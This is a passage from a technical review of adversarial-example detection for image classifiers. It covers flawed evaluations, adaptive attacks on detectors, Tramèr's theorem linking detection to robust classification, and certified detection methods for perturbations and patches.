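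In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. In the published version, the strongest group of AI agents broke 37% of defences in their original research code and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises.

### A detector tested without clean inputs

AmI, a detector from 2018, guards a face-recognition network. It strengthens neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags an image if this changes the network's answer. Its designers reported that it caught 85% to 98% of test images, depending on the attack. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) found that the test set held only adversarial images, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

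Ma and Ye also couldn't reproduce the results with the default settings, which caught only 19% to 66%. They matched the reported figures by changing one parameter, β, which controls how much AmI strengthens the chosen neurons. The original paper doesn't define β or mention changing it. The default is 60, but they needed values from 8 to 19, depending on the attack. An operator can't adjust a detector this way without knowing in advance which attack will be used.

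The evaluation left out clean images, so it could not show how many false positives such tuning causes. Ma and Ye set β to 5 and ran AmI on 6,705 images from the Carlini and Wagner attack. AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that the network labelled correctly. Those 5,385 images were failed attacks, so the false-positive rate on unaltered photographs may differ. At the default setting, AmI flagged only 10 of 4,251 correctly labelled images, but that run included just 13 images that fooled the network, too few to measure the detection rate.

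AmI's detection results also changed with the operating system and software framework. Ma and Ye's examples cover only a handful of images, and they suspect that a difference between the two published versions of the face-recognition network is part of the cause.

### A detector trained against attacks on itself

If adaptive attacks defeat a detector, its designer can include them in the detector's training. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested this idea in *Learning to Verify*. Their system leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to check the classifier's answers.

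Each training image comes with an altered copy, within a budget of 8/255, that serves three aims. It should make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, make the verifier lose sight of the right one, and produce internal activations that resemble the wrong class. To judge resemblance, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compile a signature for each class, made up of at most 256 activations that best separate its genuine members from adversarial imitations. The verifier then learns to minimize

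L = E(clean) + 1.5 × E(altered) + 0.5 × D

where each E is the verifier's error in recovering the original label, and D measures how far its probabilities on clean images differ from the classifier's.

In use, the system no longer needs the signatures. The classifier picks a label, ŷ, and the suspicion score is

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for ŷ)

If the classifier predicts "truck" and the verifier assigns "truck" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of held-out clean images predicted to be in that class score above it.

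Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared the verifier with four simpler detectors and aimed a separate attack at each one. For each test, they kept 1,000 images that made the classifier choose the intended wrong class. The table shows the percentage of these images that the detector accepted, averaged over three training runs. SVHN contains images of house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs.

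| Detector's score | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Classifier's highest probability | 99.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |
| Energy, computed from all class scores | 99.3 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100.0 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Simple classifier trained on activations | 98.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

The verifier was clearly better than the others, but more than half of the successful attacks still got past it. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 5.55% of clean images. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of them, it caught 21.5% of the attacks.

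The improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, the share of attacks that passed the verifier in one CIFAR-10 comparison rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. None of the four simpler detectors had this training, so the table doesn't show whether a verifier is a better design than, for example, an adversarially trained detector that uses activations. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but made detection slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, the verifier let through 57.2% of attacks when trained with signatures and 51.1% when trained without them.

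Two L∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training got 57.5% and 57.1% of images past the verifier, about the same as the attack they had used. Both are closely related to the training attack, so this is only modest evidence that the verifier can handle new attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack limited by L2 distance got 95.6% of its images past the verifier. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the verifier flagged only 2.7% of these adversarial images.

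The L2 attack could also make larger overall changes to CIFAR-10 images than any the verifier had trained on. Its limit was an L2 distance of 3.0, whereas changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a distance of only 1.74. STL-10 images normally have nine times as many pixels, so the same change would give a distance of about 5.2, above the attack's limit. Only 37.6% of the L2 images got past the verifier on STL-10. The size of the perturbation may therefore explain the CIFAR-10 failure better than the choice of distance does.

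The 57% figure probably understates the risk, because each attack had to produce one particular wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep whichever worked. The classifier labels about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and nearly all the attacks fooled it. If 57% get past the verifier, robust accuracy with detection is roughly 40% at best. The adversarially trained classifiers in Bunzel's comparison average 53% robust accuracy without a detector, though under different attacks and with lower accuracy on clean images.

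### When the attacker knows less

Keeping a detector's parameters secret is not enough to stop an attacker, who can build a copy of the detector and attack that instead. Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who had to train their copy on different data. On MNIST, 84% of the images that fooled a copy of the detector by Metzen and colleagues also fooled the original. Making the changes to the images 28% larger raised this to 98%. Against the detector based on common activations, an attacker with a separate twentieth of the training data needed no larger changes than one with full knowledge.

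Hiding the whole model doesn't help much either if the attacker can query it freely. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks using only the final label can match white-box attacks if they run long enough. A detector that checks for sequences of similar queries makes these attacks harder. Lee, Fang and Chang tried an adaptive attack on their own detector of this kind, and it succeeded only by adding a lot of noise to the image. They argue that any other attempt to avoid their similarity check would need as much noise, but they have not shown this for attacks in general.

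A detector can work well when attackers don't try to evade it. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes attacks made using separately trained copies of a classifier. These attacks fooled the undefended classifier about 70% of the time, and adding a detector reduced this to between 5% and 8%. The detector had been trained on the same kind of attack, and none of the attacks were designed to evade it.

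The reply is therefore reasonable only if

- the detector is unpublished and runs on the operator's own servers, so that attackers can't obtain it or train a close copy;
- attackers get few tries and can't easily tell whether an alarm stopped them;
- a successful attack is worth too little to justify studying the detector, and attackers can't reuse or sell it.

An attacker might learn little about the detector in a face-recognition gate that locks after three failures, but could study one that a company downloads from a public repository or ships inside a phone app. For cases in between, an operator needs to test the detector against attackers with partial knowledge. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), for example, measured how well nine defences worked against an adaptive black-box attacker of increasing strength.

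### A checklist for a credible evaluation

1. The designers state the budget, the distance and what the attacker knows, then fix every setting before testing. They don't retune the detector for each attack, as the AmI results required.
2. They design an attack for this particular detector. Its goal should be simple, and progress towards it should always bring the attacker closer to an accepted wrong label. Results from older attacks are only a first check.
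3. They look for signs that the attack is failing for technical reasons. More steps or more starting points should make little difference, a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and a very large budget should bring accuracy to zero.
4. They try every wrong class and several attacks, and count an image as lost if any attempt succeeds.
5. They include clean inputs and report both the true- and false-positive rates. Carlini and Wagner suggest giving at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.
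6. They report how many attacks fool the classifier, how many of those evade the detector, and how many inputs do both, as Yun and colleagues do. If 60% of attacks fool the classifier and half of those evade the detector, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time.
7. They test the same classifier without the detector, and an adversarially trained classifier, under equally strong attacks. Otherwise nobody can tell how much the detector contributes.
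8. They use several image collections, including harder ones than MNIST, and more than one type of distance, and check that every altered image stays within its budget.
9. If the system makes random choices, they run it repeatedly on the same input. Tramèr and colleagues found one defence that mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could simply resubmit an image until the system made a mistake.
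10. They release the code and the trained networks so that other people can attack them.

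## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier than classifying them correctly?

Many researchers turned to detection because noticing an attack looked easier than classifying the altered image correctly. Tramèr proved in 2022 that, if computing time doesn't matter, the perturbations a detector can handle are at most twice as large as those a classifier can.

If a team claimed that its CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 90% at a budget of 4/255, most specialists would doubt it, because the best classifiers of the time reached about 79%. If another team claimed that its detector gave a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255 on the same dataset, the claim would be harder to judge, since detectors have no such established record. By Tramèr's theorem, the two claims are equivalent apart from the computing time.

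### Turning a detector into a classifier

Let D be a classifier with a detector attached, so that it returns either a label or ⊥. To build an ordinary classifier that withstands perturbations of up to ε/2, take an input x̂, which may be clean or altered, and do the following:

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a label, output that label.
2. If D returns ⊥, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and output its label.
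3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

The theorem states that this classifier's robust accuracy at distance ε/2 is at least as high as D's robust accuracy with detection at distance ε.

To see why, take a clean image x with true label y on which D succeeds. D then labels x correctly, and it returns either y or ⊥ for everything within ε of x. An attacker changes x into x̂, moving it by at most ε/2. If D accepts x̂, the label must be y. If D rejects x̂, the search in step 2 cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may find some other accepted input, x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far away it can be:

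d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and D's label for it must be y. The new classifier is therefore right on every image where D succeeds. It loses no accuracy on clean images, because it copies D's label whenever D gives one. It may even gain some by correctly labelling clean images that D wrongly rejects.

A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the clean inputs be the point 0, labelled "cat", and the point 1, labelled "dog". The detector accepts only inputs within 0.1 of one of these points. An attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.8 can move a cat only as far as 0.8, where the detector rejects it. Now suppose an attacker who can shift inputs by up to 0.4 moves a cat to 0.4. The detector rejects this input too, so the classifier searches for accepted inputs within 0.4 of it, between 0 and 0.8. The only ones lie between 0 and 0.1,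 and all of them are cats, so the classifier answers "cat". Choosing the nearest accepted input gives the same answer.

No classifier on this line can withstand shifts of 0.5, because an input at 0.5 could have started as either animal. A detector has a factor-of-two advantage because it can decline to answer in the middle.

Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips two digits of 000, the receiver might get 011, which is recognizably an error because it isn't a valid message. But the closest valid message is 111, so the receiver can't correct it. If noise flips only one digit, the closest valid message is the right one. The code can therefore detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. In Tramèr's construction, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's perturbation to noise.

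### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, a detector can search everything within ε/2 of each input x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently from x̂. If the search finds one, the detector rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

Suppose this detector accepts some x̂ with a wrong label, and x̂ is within ε of a clean image x. Since the detector accepted x̂, the classifier gives every input within ε/2 of x̂ the same wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier mislabels an input within ε/2 of x and isn't robust on x at that distance. On the line, a classifier that labels inputs below 0.5 "cat" and inputs above it "dog" is robust to shifts of 0.4. The detector built from it rejects everything between 0.1 and 0.9, just as the original detector did.

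Building a detector from a classifier in this way lowers accuracy on clean images. The detector labels a clean image correctly only if the classifier is robust on that image, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. A detector built from the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 is 73.71%, would have a robust accuracy with detection of about 74% at 16/255. Of every 100 clean images, it would also reject about 20 that the classifier labels correctly.

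### Why an unusable classifier matters

Nobody could run the classifier from the first construction. When ε/2 is 4/255, most colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine levels, so the search covers about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient-based search would be faster but could miss the accepted inputs.

The result still matters because the construction uses the detector as it is and needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing time. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for one simple artificial task, robust classification takes more examples than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. Adversarial training also reaches 100% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, but makes errors on new ones. If extra computation doesn't help much, a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy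 would be almost as much of a breakthrough as a fast one.

Later results weaken this argument a little, because image generators can evidently turn computation into useful training data. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained without extra photographs rose from 66.10% in 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Both models learned from artificially generated images, 100 million in 2021 and 300 million in 2024. Training the newer model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

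That computation happens during training, though, while Tramèr's classifier does its extra work after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that extra work at this later stage can also help. They construct a task on which a defender who computes more after seeing the input withstands attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. But the task is generative, meaning that a question can have many valid answers, and they built it from cryptographic tools for the proof. For image classification, Tramèr's assumption is still a reasonable guess.

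### Testing published claims

The theorem gives reviewers a quick check on any new detector: work out what classifier the reported results imply, and ask whether anyone would believe in it. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used a cautious lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − (clean error) − (false-positive rate) − (share of attacks missed)

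A 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 19% at an L2 budget of 4. Together, these figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at an L2 budget of 2. The detector's results on handwritten digits were even stranger, because the budget of 8.9 exceeded the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which a detector should not reject.

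Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows eight of the 14, including a CIFAR-10 detector from Miller and colleagues (2019) and the noise-based detector from Roth and colleagues (2019), which Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

| Detector | Images | Detection budget | Accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
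| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Switching off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Principal components | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
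| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

The margins vary a lot. The method that switches off parts of the network is only 7 points over, and it was also the hardest detector for Carlini and Wagner to defeat. A designer could object that Tramèr treats the results as estimates of the worst case, when most of these papers reported results only against particular attacks, but the designer would then be conceding his main point.

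Passing the check is only weak evidence that a detector is robust. The detector by Roth and colleagues passed, but adaptive attacks defeat it completely. The layer-comparison detector by Yun and colleagues would also pass, because the formula gives about 72% for its worst result against ordinary attacks at 8/255, below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at 4/255. But when paired with an ordinary classifier, this detector stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks that directly targeted the whole system.

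### What to compare a new detector with today

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so a new detection claim needs newer baselines. But the records have not been broken for some time. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the team behind the 73.71% model first for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which appears in the table, is a collection of small images in 100 classes.

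| Images | Classifier's budget | Best robust accuracy | Compare with detectors at |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | L∞, 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | L2, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | L∞, 16/255 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | L∞, 8/255 |

The 87.28% and 62.12% figures may be slightly too high. Both are for versions of MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's activations, and both come from tests using only the standard set of attacks. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse's accuracy on RobustBench falls from 44.78% to 42.25% under attacks better suited to the method.

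Most CIFAR-10 detectors are tested at 8/255, so they should be compared with a classifier at 4/255, a budget the leaderboard doesn't cover. Tramèr's figure of 79% is from 2021. The current leader's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on clean images. The midpoint, about 84%, is a rough guess but probably a better baseline than 79%.

Some of the old claims are still implausible by these standards. The Mahalanobis detector's results imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, which the current leader doesn't reach even at 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 will level off near the human level of 90%, however large classifiers get. A detector with more than 90% robust accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that is more accurate than people at 8/255.

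### Where the theorem stops

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the size of the single block of pixels it covers, violates this inequality. Adding a 25-pixel patch to one corner of a CIFAR-10 image and then another to the opposite corner takes two steps of size 25, but a single block covering both patches would have to cover the entire image, or 1,024 pixels. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to patch detectors. It would apply if the budget counted changed pixels wherever they were, but that describes a stronger attacker.

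The theorem also assumes a fixed system. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo et al., 2023) studies a system that adapts to each batch of inputs before labelling them and can also reject inputs. The paper shows that, under some conditions, adding rejection to such a system triples the perturbation it can withstand, although the method isn't guaranteed to find a suitable model. The practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which the paper compares with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same budget. Since the system can reject inputs, it is arguably fairer to compare it with ordinary classifiers at 4/255, and it falls short of their roughly 79%.

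The theorem also does not cover attackers with limited knowledge or computing power. Robust accuracy with detection counts an image as a failure if any harmful alteration exists, even one that nobody could find. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) bases its defence on the difficulty of finding such alterations. The attacker can query a hidden classifier but has limited time to find a change that gets a wrong label accepted. A detector could be useful in that setting even if its robust accuracy is low. Tramèr's construction would not turn it into a good classifier, because the construction's search might find a harmful input that the attacker had missed.

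The largest gap in Tramèr's theorem is computing time, because the theorem turns even an efficient detector into an inefficient classifier. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) constructs a task that has a very robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm can learn one if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. An efficient detector for that task would not contradict this result, so there may be tasks where detection is feasible and robust classification isn't. Tramèr doubts that classifying ordinary photographs is such a task, because human vision copes with small perturbations and must do so efficiently.

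### The cost of attacking, defending and checking

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compare how hard the attacker's and defender's problems are in the worst case. For a network f with parameters θ, the two problems are

- attack: is there an x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)?
- robust training: are there parameters θ such that f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) for every x′ within ε of x?

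They prove that the attack problem is NP-complete for networks that use ReLU. A proposed x′ can be checked quickly by running the network, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Certifying that no such x′ exists is the complementary problem, and is coNP-complete. Robust training is harder, because even checking a proposed θ means ruling out every possible attack. It belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most theorists believe to be strictly harder than NP, and it is among the hardest problems in that class even when the network has to be robust on only one input.

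A defender can reverse this imbalance by working at runtime. Marro and Lombardi's detector, Counter-Attack, attacks every input and flags it if the attack finds a different label within ε. If an attacker has changed the label of a clean image x by perturbing it into x′ within that distance, then x is a nearby input with a different label from x′, so a detector with a perfect search will flag x′. Running the detector is NP-hard, while evading it with a perturbation larger than ε is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These are worst-case results, and Marro and Lombardi expect evasion to be easy in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

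Counter-Attack is essentially Tramèr's second construction, and it has the same weakness on clean images. The ordinary classifier that RobustBench lists for comparison correctly labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but 0% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. With ε set to 8/255, Counter-Attack would flag every clean image that this classifier gets right, so the detector is only useful with a classifier that is already robust.

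The worst-case results also may not apply to typical networks, since the proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Marro and Lombardi's own experiment suggests that real attacks find adversarial inputs almost as close to the original as possible. They ran seven fast attacks on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used an exact solver to find the true distance to the nearest input with a different label. On average, the fast attacks overestimated that distance by 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. A defender could therefore replace the perfect search with fast attacks and lose little accuracy, but the defense would no longer be guaranteed to work.

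The networks were tiny, with at most about 80,000 parameters, while some robust CIFAR-10 classifiers have more than 300 million. A quicker version of the attacks was about as accurate and took eight hours on a desktop computer. If those eight hours cover all 18 networks in the experiment, each image took roughly 0.7 seconds, which is already too slow for a car.

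## Can a detector be proved to work?

Attacks can show that a detector fails, but they can't show that it works, because somebody may find a better attack. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. Its value depends on which inputs it covers and what it assumes. Published proofs about detectors cover

- every change within a budget to a particular clean image;
- a property of the detector's score, under assumptions about the attack and the network;
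- arbitrary inputs, with no limit on the change, in learning problems that meet certain conditions.

### Certifying every small change to an image

A certified detector comes with a proof that, for a given clean image, no allowed change leads to a wrong label that the detector accepts. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built one by adding rejection, ⊥, to the classifier's list of classes. The network gives ⊥ a score like any other class and rejects the image if that score is the highest. For an image with true label y, the proof must establish that

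max( score_y(x′) − score_k(x′), score_⊥(x′) − score_k(x′) ) ≥ 0

for every wrong class k and every altered image x′ within the budget. Either the right label or rejection then always scores at least as high as any wrong label.

Nobody can check every x′ separately, so the proof uses ranges. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. Suppose a network has a single input pixel with value 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, so the pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If a neuron computes ReLU(10x − 4), its activation z lies between 0 and 2. For a whole layer, let m be the midpoints of the incoming ranges and r their half-widths. Before ReLU, the outgoing ranges have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the layer's weights, |W| their absolute values, and b the layer's constants.

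Suppose this small network has the classes "cat", "dog" and ⊥, and the picture shows a cat.

| Activation z | Cat score minus dog score | ⊥ score minus dog score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | cat |
| 1 (clean image) | 0.5 | 0.0 | cat |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | ⊥ |

The differences are 1.5 − z and z − 1. Each is negative for some values of z, so neither "cat" nor ⊥ beats "dog" everywhere. But their average is always 0.25, and two numbers with a positive average can't both be negative, so "dog" never wins. For larger networks, the certifier searches for a weighted average of the two differences that stays at or above zero across the whole range.

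The ranges are often wider than they need to be. If two neurons both copy the pixel, their difference is always zero, but the intervals only show that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This extra width grows from layer to layer, so the method usually proves little about a network trained in the ordinary way. Sheikholeslami and colleagues therefore used the bounds during training, penalizing errors on clean images, worst-case errors when only the right label counts as correct, and worst-case errors when rejection also counts as correct.

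On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved an error of at most 63.63% at a budget of 8/255, or a robust accuracy with detection of at least 36.37%. Tramèr gives the figure as 37% and compares it with a certified classifier from 2020. He proved that a classifier certified at half the budget implies a detector with the same accuracy at the full budget.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half that budget |
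|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

Tramèr takes the close match as further evidence that detection allows about twice the perturbation and little more. He also warns that the comparison means less for certified systems than for others, because anyone with unlimited computing time could certify a robust classifier by checking every altered image. A large mismatch would therefore not have been surprising.

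These percentages are guaranteed minimums, whereas attack-based figures such as the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench are upper limits. But obtaining the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. The certified detector correctly labelled only 44.4% of clean images when trained for 8/255 and 33.6% when trained for 16/255, compared with well over 90% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

A later design, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), uses several rejection classes. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues argue that a single class may be too simple to capture all the altered images around a clean one. An extra layer could give one class a more complicated shape, but it would loosen the bounds. In their first attempt, with ten rejection classes, several classes caught the same images, and a small CIFAR-10 network did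 worse than with one class. Adding a penalty for idle classes fixed this. They report that certified accuracy improved by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST over a single rejection class.

Tighter bounds also help a little. For each neuron whose range includes both negative and positive values, β-CROWN considers the two cases separately. N such neurons can have 2ᴺ combinations, which makes the method too slow for training. When Baharlouei and colleagues used it to check networks they had already trained, certified accuracy rose by 1% to 2%.

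### Using the proof at runtime

All these certificates are for clean images whose labels the designer knows. At runtime, the operator receives an input that may already have been altered and can't tell whether the original was one of the certified 37%.

An operator can instead attempt a proof for each input as it arrives. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) describes a detector that tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of the input, and flags the input if the proof fails. No valid proof exists for a successful attack that changes the image by at most ε, because the clean original is within ε of the input and has a different label. The detector therefore flags every such attack, however the attacker found it.

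Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack relies on the same fact, but it searches for the nearby image instead of trying to rule it out. An incomplete search can miss attacks, whereas an incomplete proof causes false alarms. Wong and Kolter's classifier for handwritten digits had a proven error below 5.8% for any change of less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it accepted only images that passed the proof, it would correctly label and accept more than 94% of clean digits. Certified accuracy on photographs is far lower.

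Zhang and colleagues base their detector on a different bound. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves its list of scores by at most L times that distance. The margin, q, is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Suppose an attacker turns a clean image x, labelled "cat", into x̂, labelled "dog". "Cat" was ahead of "dog" by at least q(x), and "dog" is now ahead of "cat" by at least q(x̂). The difference between the two scores has changed by at least the sum, so

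q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 × L × (L2 distance between x and x̂)

The factor √2 allows for the two scores moving in opposite directions. The operator doesn't know q(x), but q(x) is never negative. A detector that flags every input with a margin of √2 × L × ε or less therefore catches every label-changing attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.71.

This works for networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant L. Zhang and colleagues report 100% certified detection on CIFAR-10 with one such network, SortNet. For ordinary networks, the provable bounds on L are so large that the detector would flag every input.

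Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate L for ordinary networks by attacking the received input and measuring how fast its margin falls. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, their detectors rejected every attack they tried within the budget, and the proof applied to 62% to 82% of those attacks. It applies only if the estimate is at least

L* = (q(x) + q(x̂)) / (√2 × distance between x and x̂)

Calculating L* requires the clean image, which an experimenter who made the attack has but an operator doesn't. The 62–82% figure also describes a set of known attacks. An attacker could search for others on which the estimate is too low, and the proof doesn't cover those.

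For the simpler of their two detectors, the estimated L cancels out, so the rule flags an input if an attack starting from it changes its label within ε. This is Counter-Attack with an ordinary search. The second detector flags all of those inputs and possibly more. Ordinary classifiers are easy to attack, so false alarms are very common. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the second detector flagged 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially training the classifier reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

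### Certificates for patches

An adversarial patch can change the pixels under it by any amount, so a detector can't rely on a limit on each pixel's change. Most certified patch detectors instead cover up parts of the image. The designer chooses masks so that every possible patch up to a stated size lies completely under at least one of them. The detector classifies the image once with each mask and raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image.

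Suppose a clean photograph of a stop sign gets the label "stop" under every mask. An attacker adds a patch that changes the label to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the whole patch. Under that mask, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one, so its label is still "stop". The labels differ, so the detector raises an alarm, whatever the patch looks like.

The proof requires the network to label every masked copy of the clean image correctly. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the network reads as 100 km/h when a mask covers one part of it. An attacker who puts the patch there may be able to make the network read "100" under every mask, so that no two masked copies disagree. Zhou and colleagues attacked images that lacked a certificate for this reason. With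 a patch 32 pixels wide, they succeeded on almost all of those from ImageNet and more than a quarter of those from a traffic-sign dataset.

Their own detector, HiCert, also looks at confidence, the probability that the network gives to its chosen label. It certifies a clean image if every wrongly labelled masked copy has a confidence below a threshold τ. At runtime it raises an alarm if

1. any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or
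2. any masked copy gets the same label with a confidence below τ.

One of the masked copies hides the patch. If that copy gets the right label, it disagrees with the attacker's label, which raises an alarm under the first rule. If it gets a wrong label, its confidence is below τ, because the patch can't affect it. It then either disagrees with the attacker's label or agrees with low confidence, and both raise an alarm.

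For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, the difference between clean accuracy and certified accuracy was 9.1% for ViP, the best earlier method, and 0.1% for HiCert. But the extra certificates don't make more images usable. The first rule raises an alarm on a clean image if the network labels it correctly but gives one of its masked copies a different label. This happens with every correctly labelled image that HiCert certifies and the older rule doesn't, so all of these images would count as failures in robust accuracy with detection.

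HiCert does stop an attacker from exploiting them. Zhou and colleagues accept the loss of usable images because they are concerned with safety-critical systems, where an undetected error does more harm than an alarm. For other uses, the alarms may be too frequent. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls frequent use of the fallback a weakness of certified detection in general, and focuses on certified recovery, which guarantees the right label despite the patch.

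HiCert's certificate also requires the true label, so designers can issue it only before deployment, for images they have labelled. *MRCert* (2026) addresses the harder problem of certifying inputs after deployment, when they may already contain a patch.

### Proofs about a detector's score

Some designers prove that an attack must disturb a particular measurement. Such a proof can apply to large networks without tracking every neuron, but it depends on assumptions about how the attack affects the network's internal activity.

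#### KoALA

Li and Shoukry (2025), in *KoALA*, start from the idea that an attacker with a limited budget can either change many internal features slightly or a few features a lot. Their detector converts each image into a list of positive features that add up to 1, and stores the average list, or prototype, for each class. It then finds the closest prototype in two ways. If c is a prototype and p the features of the input, the first distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

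KL = c₁ log(c₁/p₁) + … + c_d log(c_d/p_d)

The second distance counts the features in which c and p differ by more than τ times their average difference. If both distances give the same class, the detector returns that class. Otherwise it rejects the input.

Suppose the cat prototype is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the dog prototype is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and τ is 0.6. An attacker takes an image whose features exactly match the cat prototype and changes the first and last, which gives (0.15, 0.3, 0.2, 0.35).

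| Distance | To cat | To dog | Class chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.27 | 0.05 | dog |
| Number of features that differ | 2 | 4 | cat |

The two choices disagree, so the detector rejects the image.

Li and Shoukry's theorem states that, if five conditions hold, no perturbation within the budget can make both distances favour the same wrong class.

| Condition | Can the operator check it? |
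|---|---|
| The features are positive and add up to 1 | Yes, the design ensures it |
| The attack moves the features by a distance of at most ε | Only with a proven limit on how strongly the network reacts to pixel changes |
| No feature changes by more than 3/16 of its clean value | No, this requires the clean image |
| Both distances pick the right class for the clean image | No, this requires the clean image and its label |
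| The prototypes of the right and wrong classes differ enough in at least one feature | Yes, in advance, for each pair of classes |

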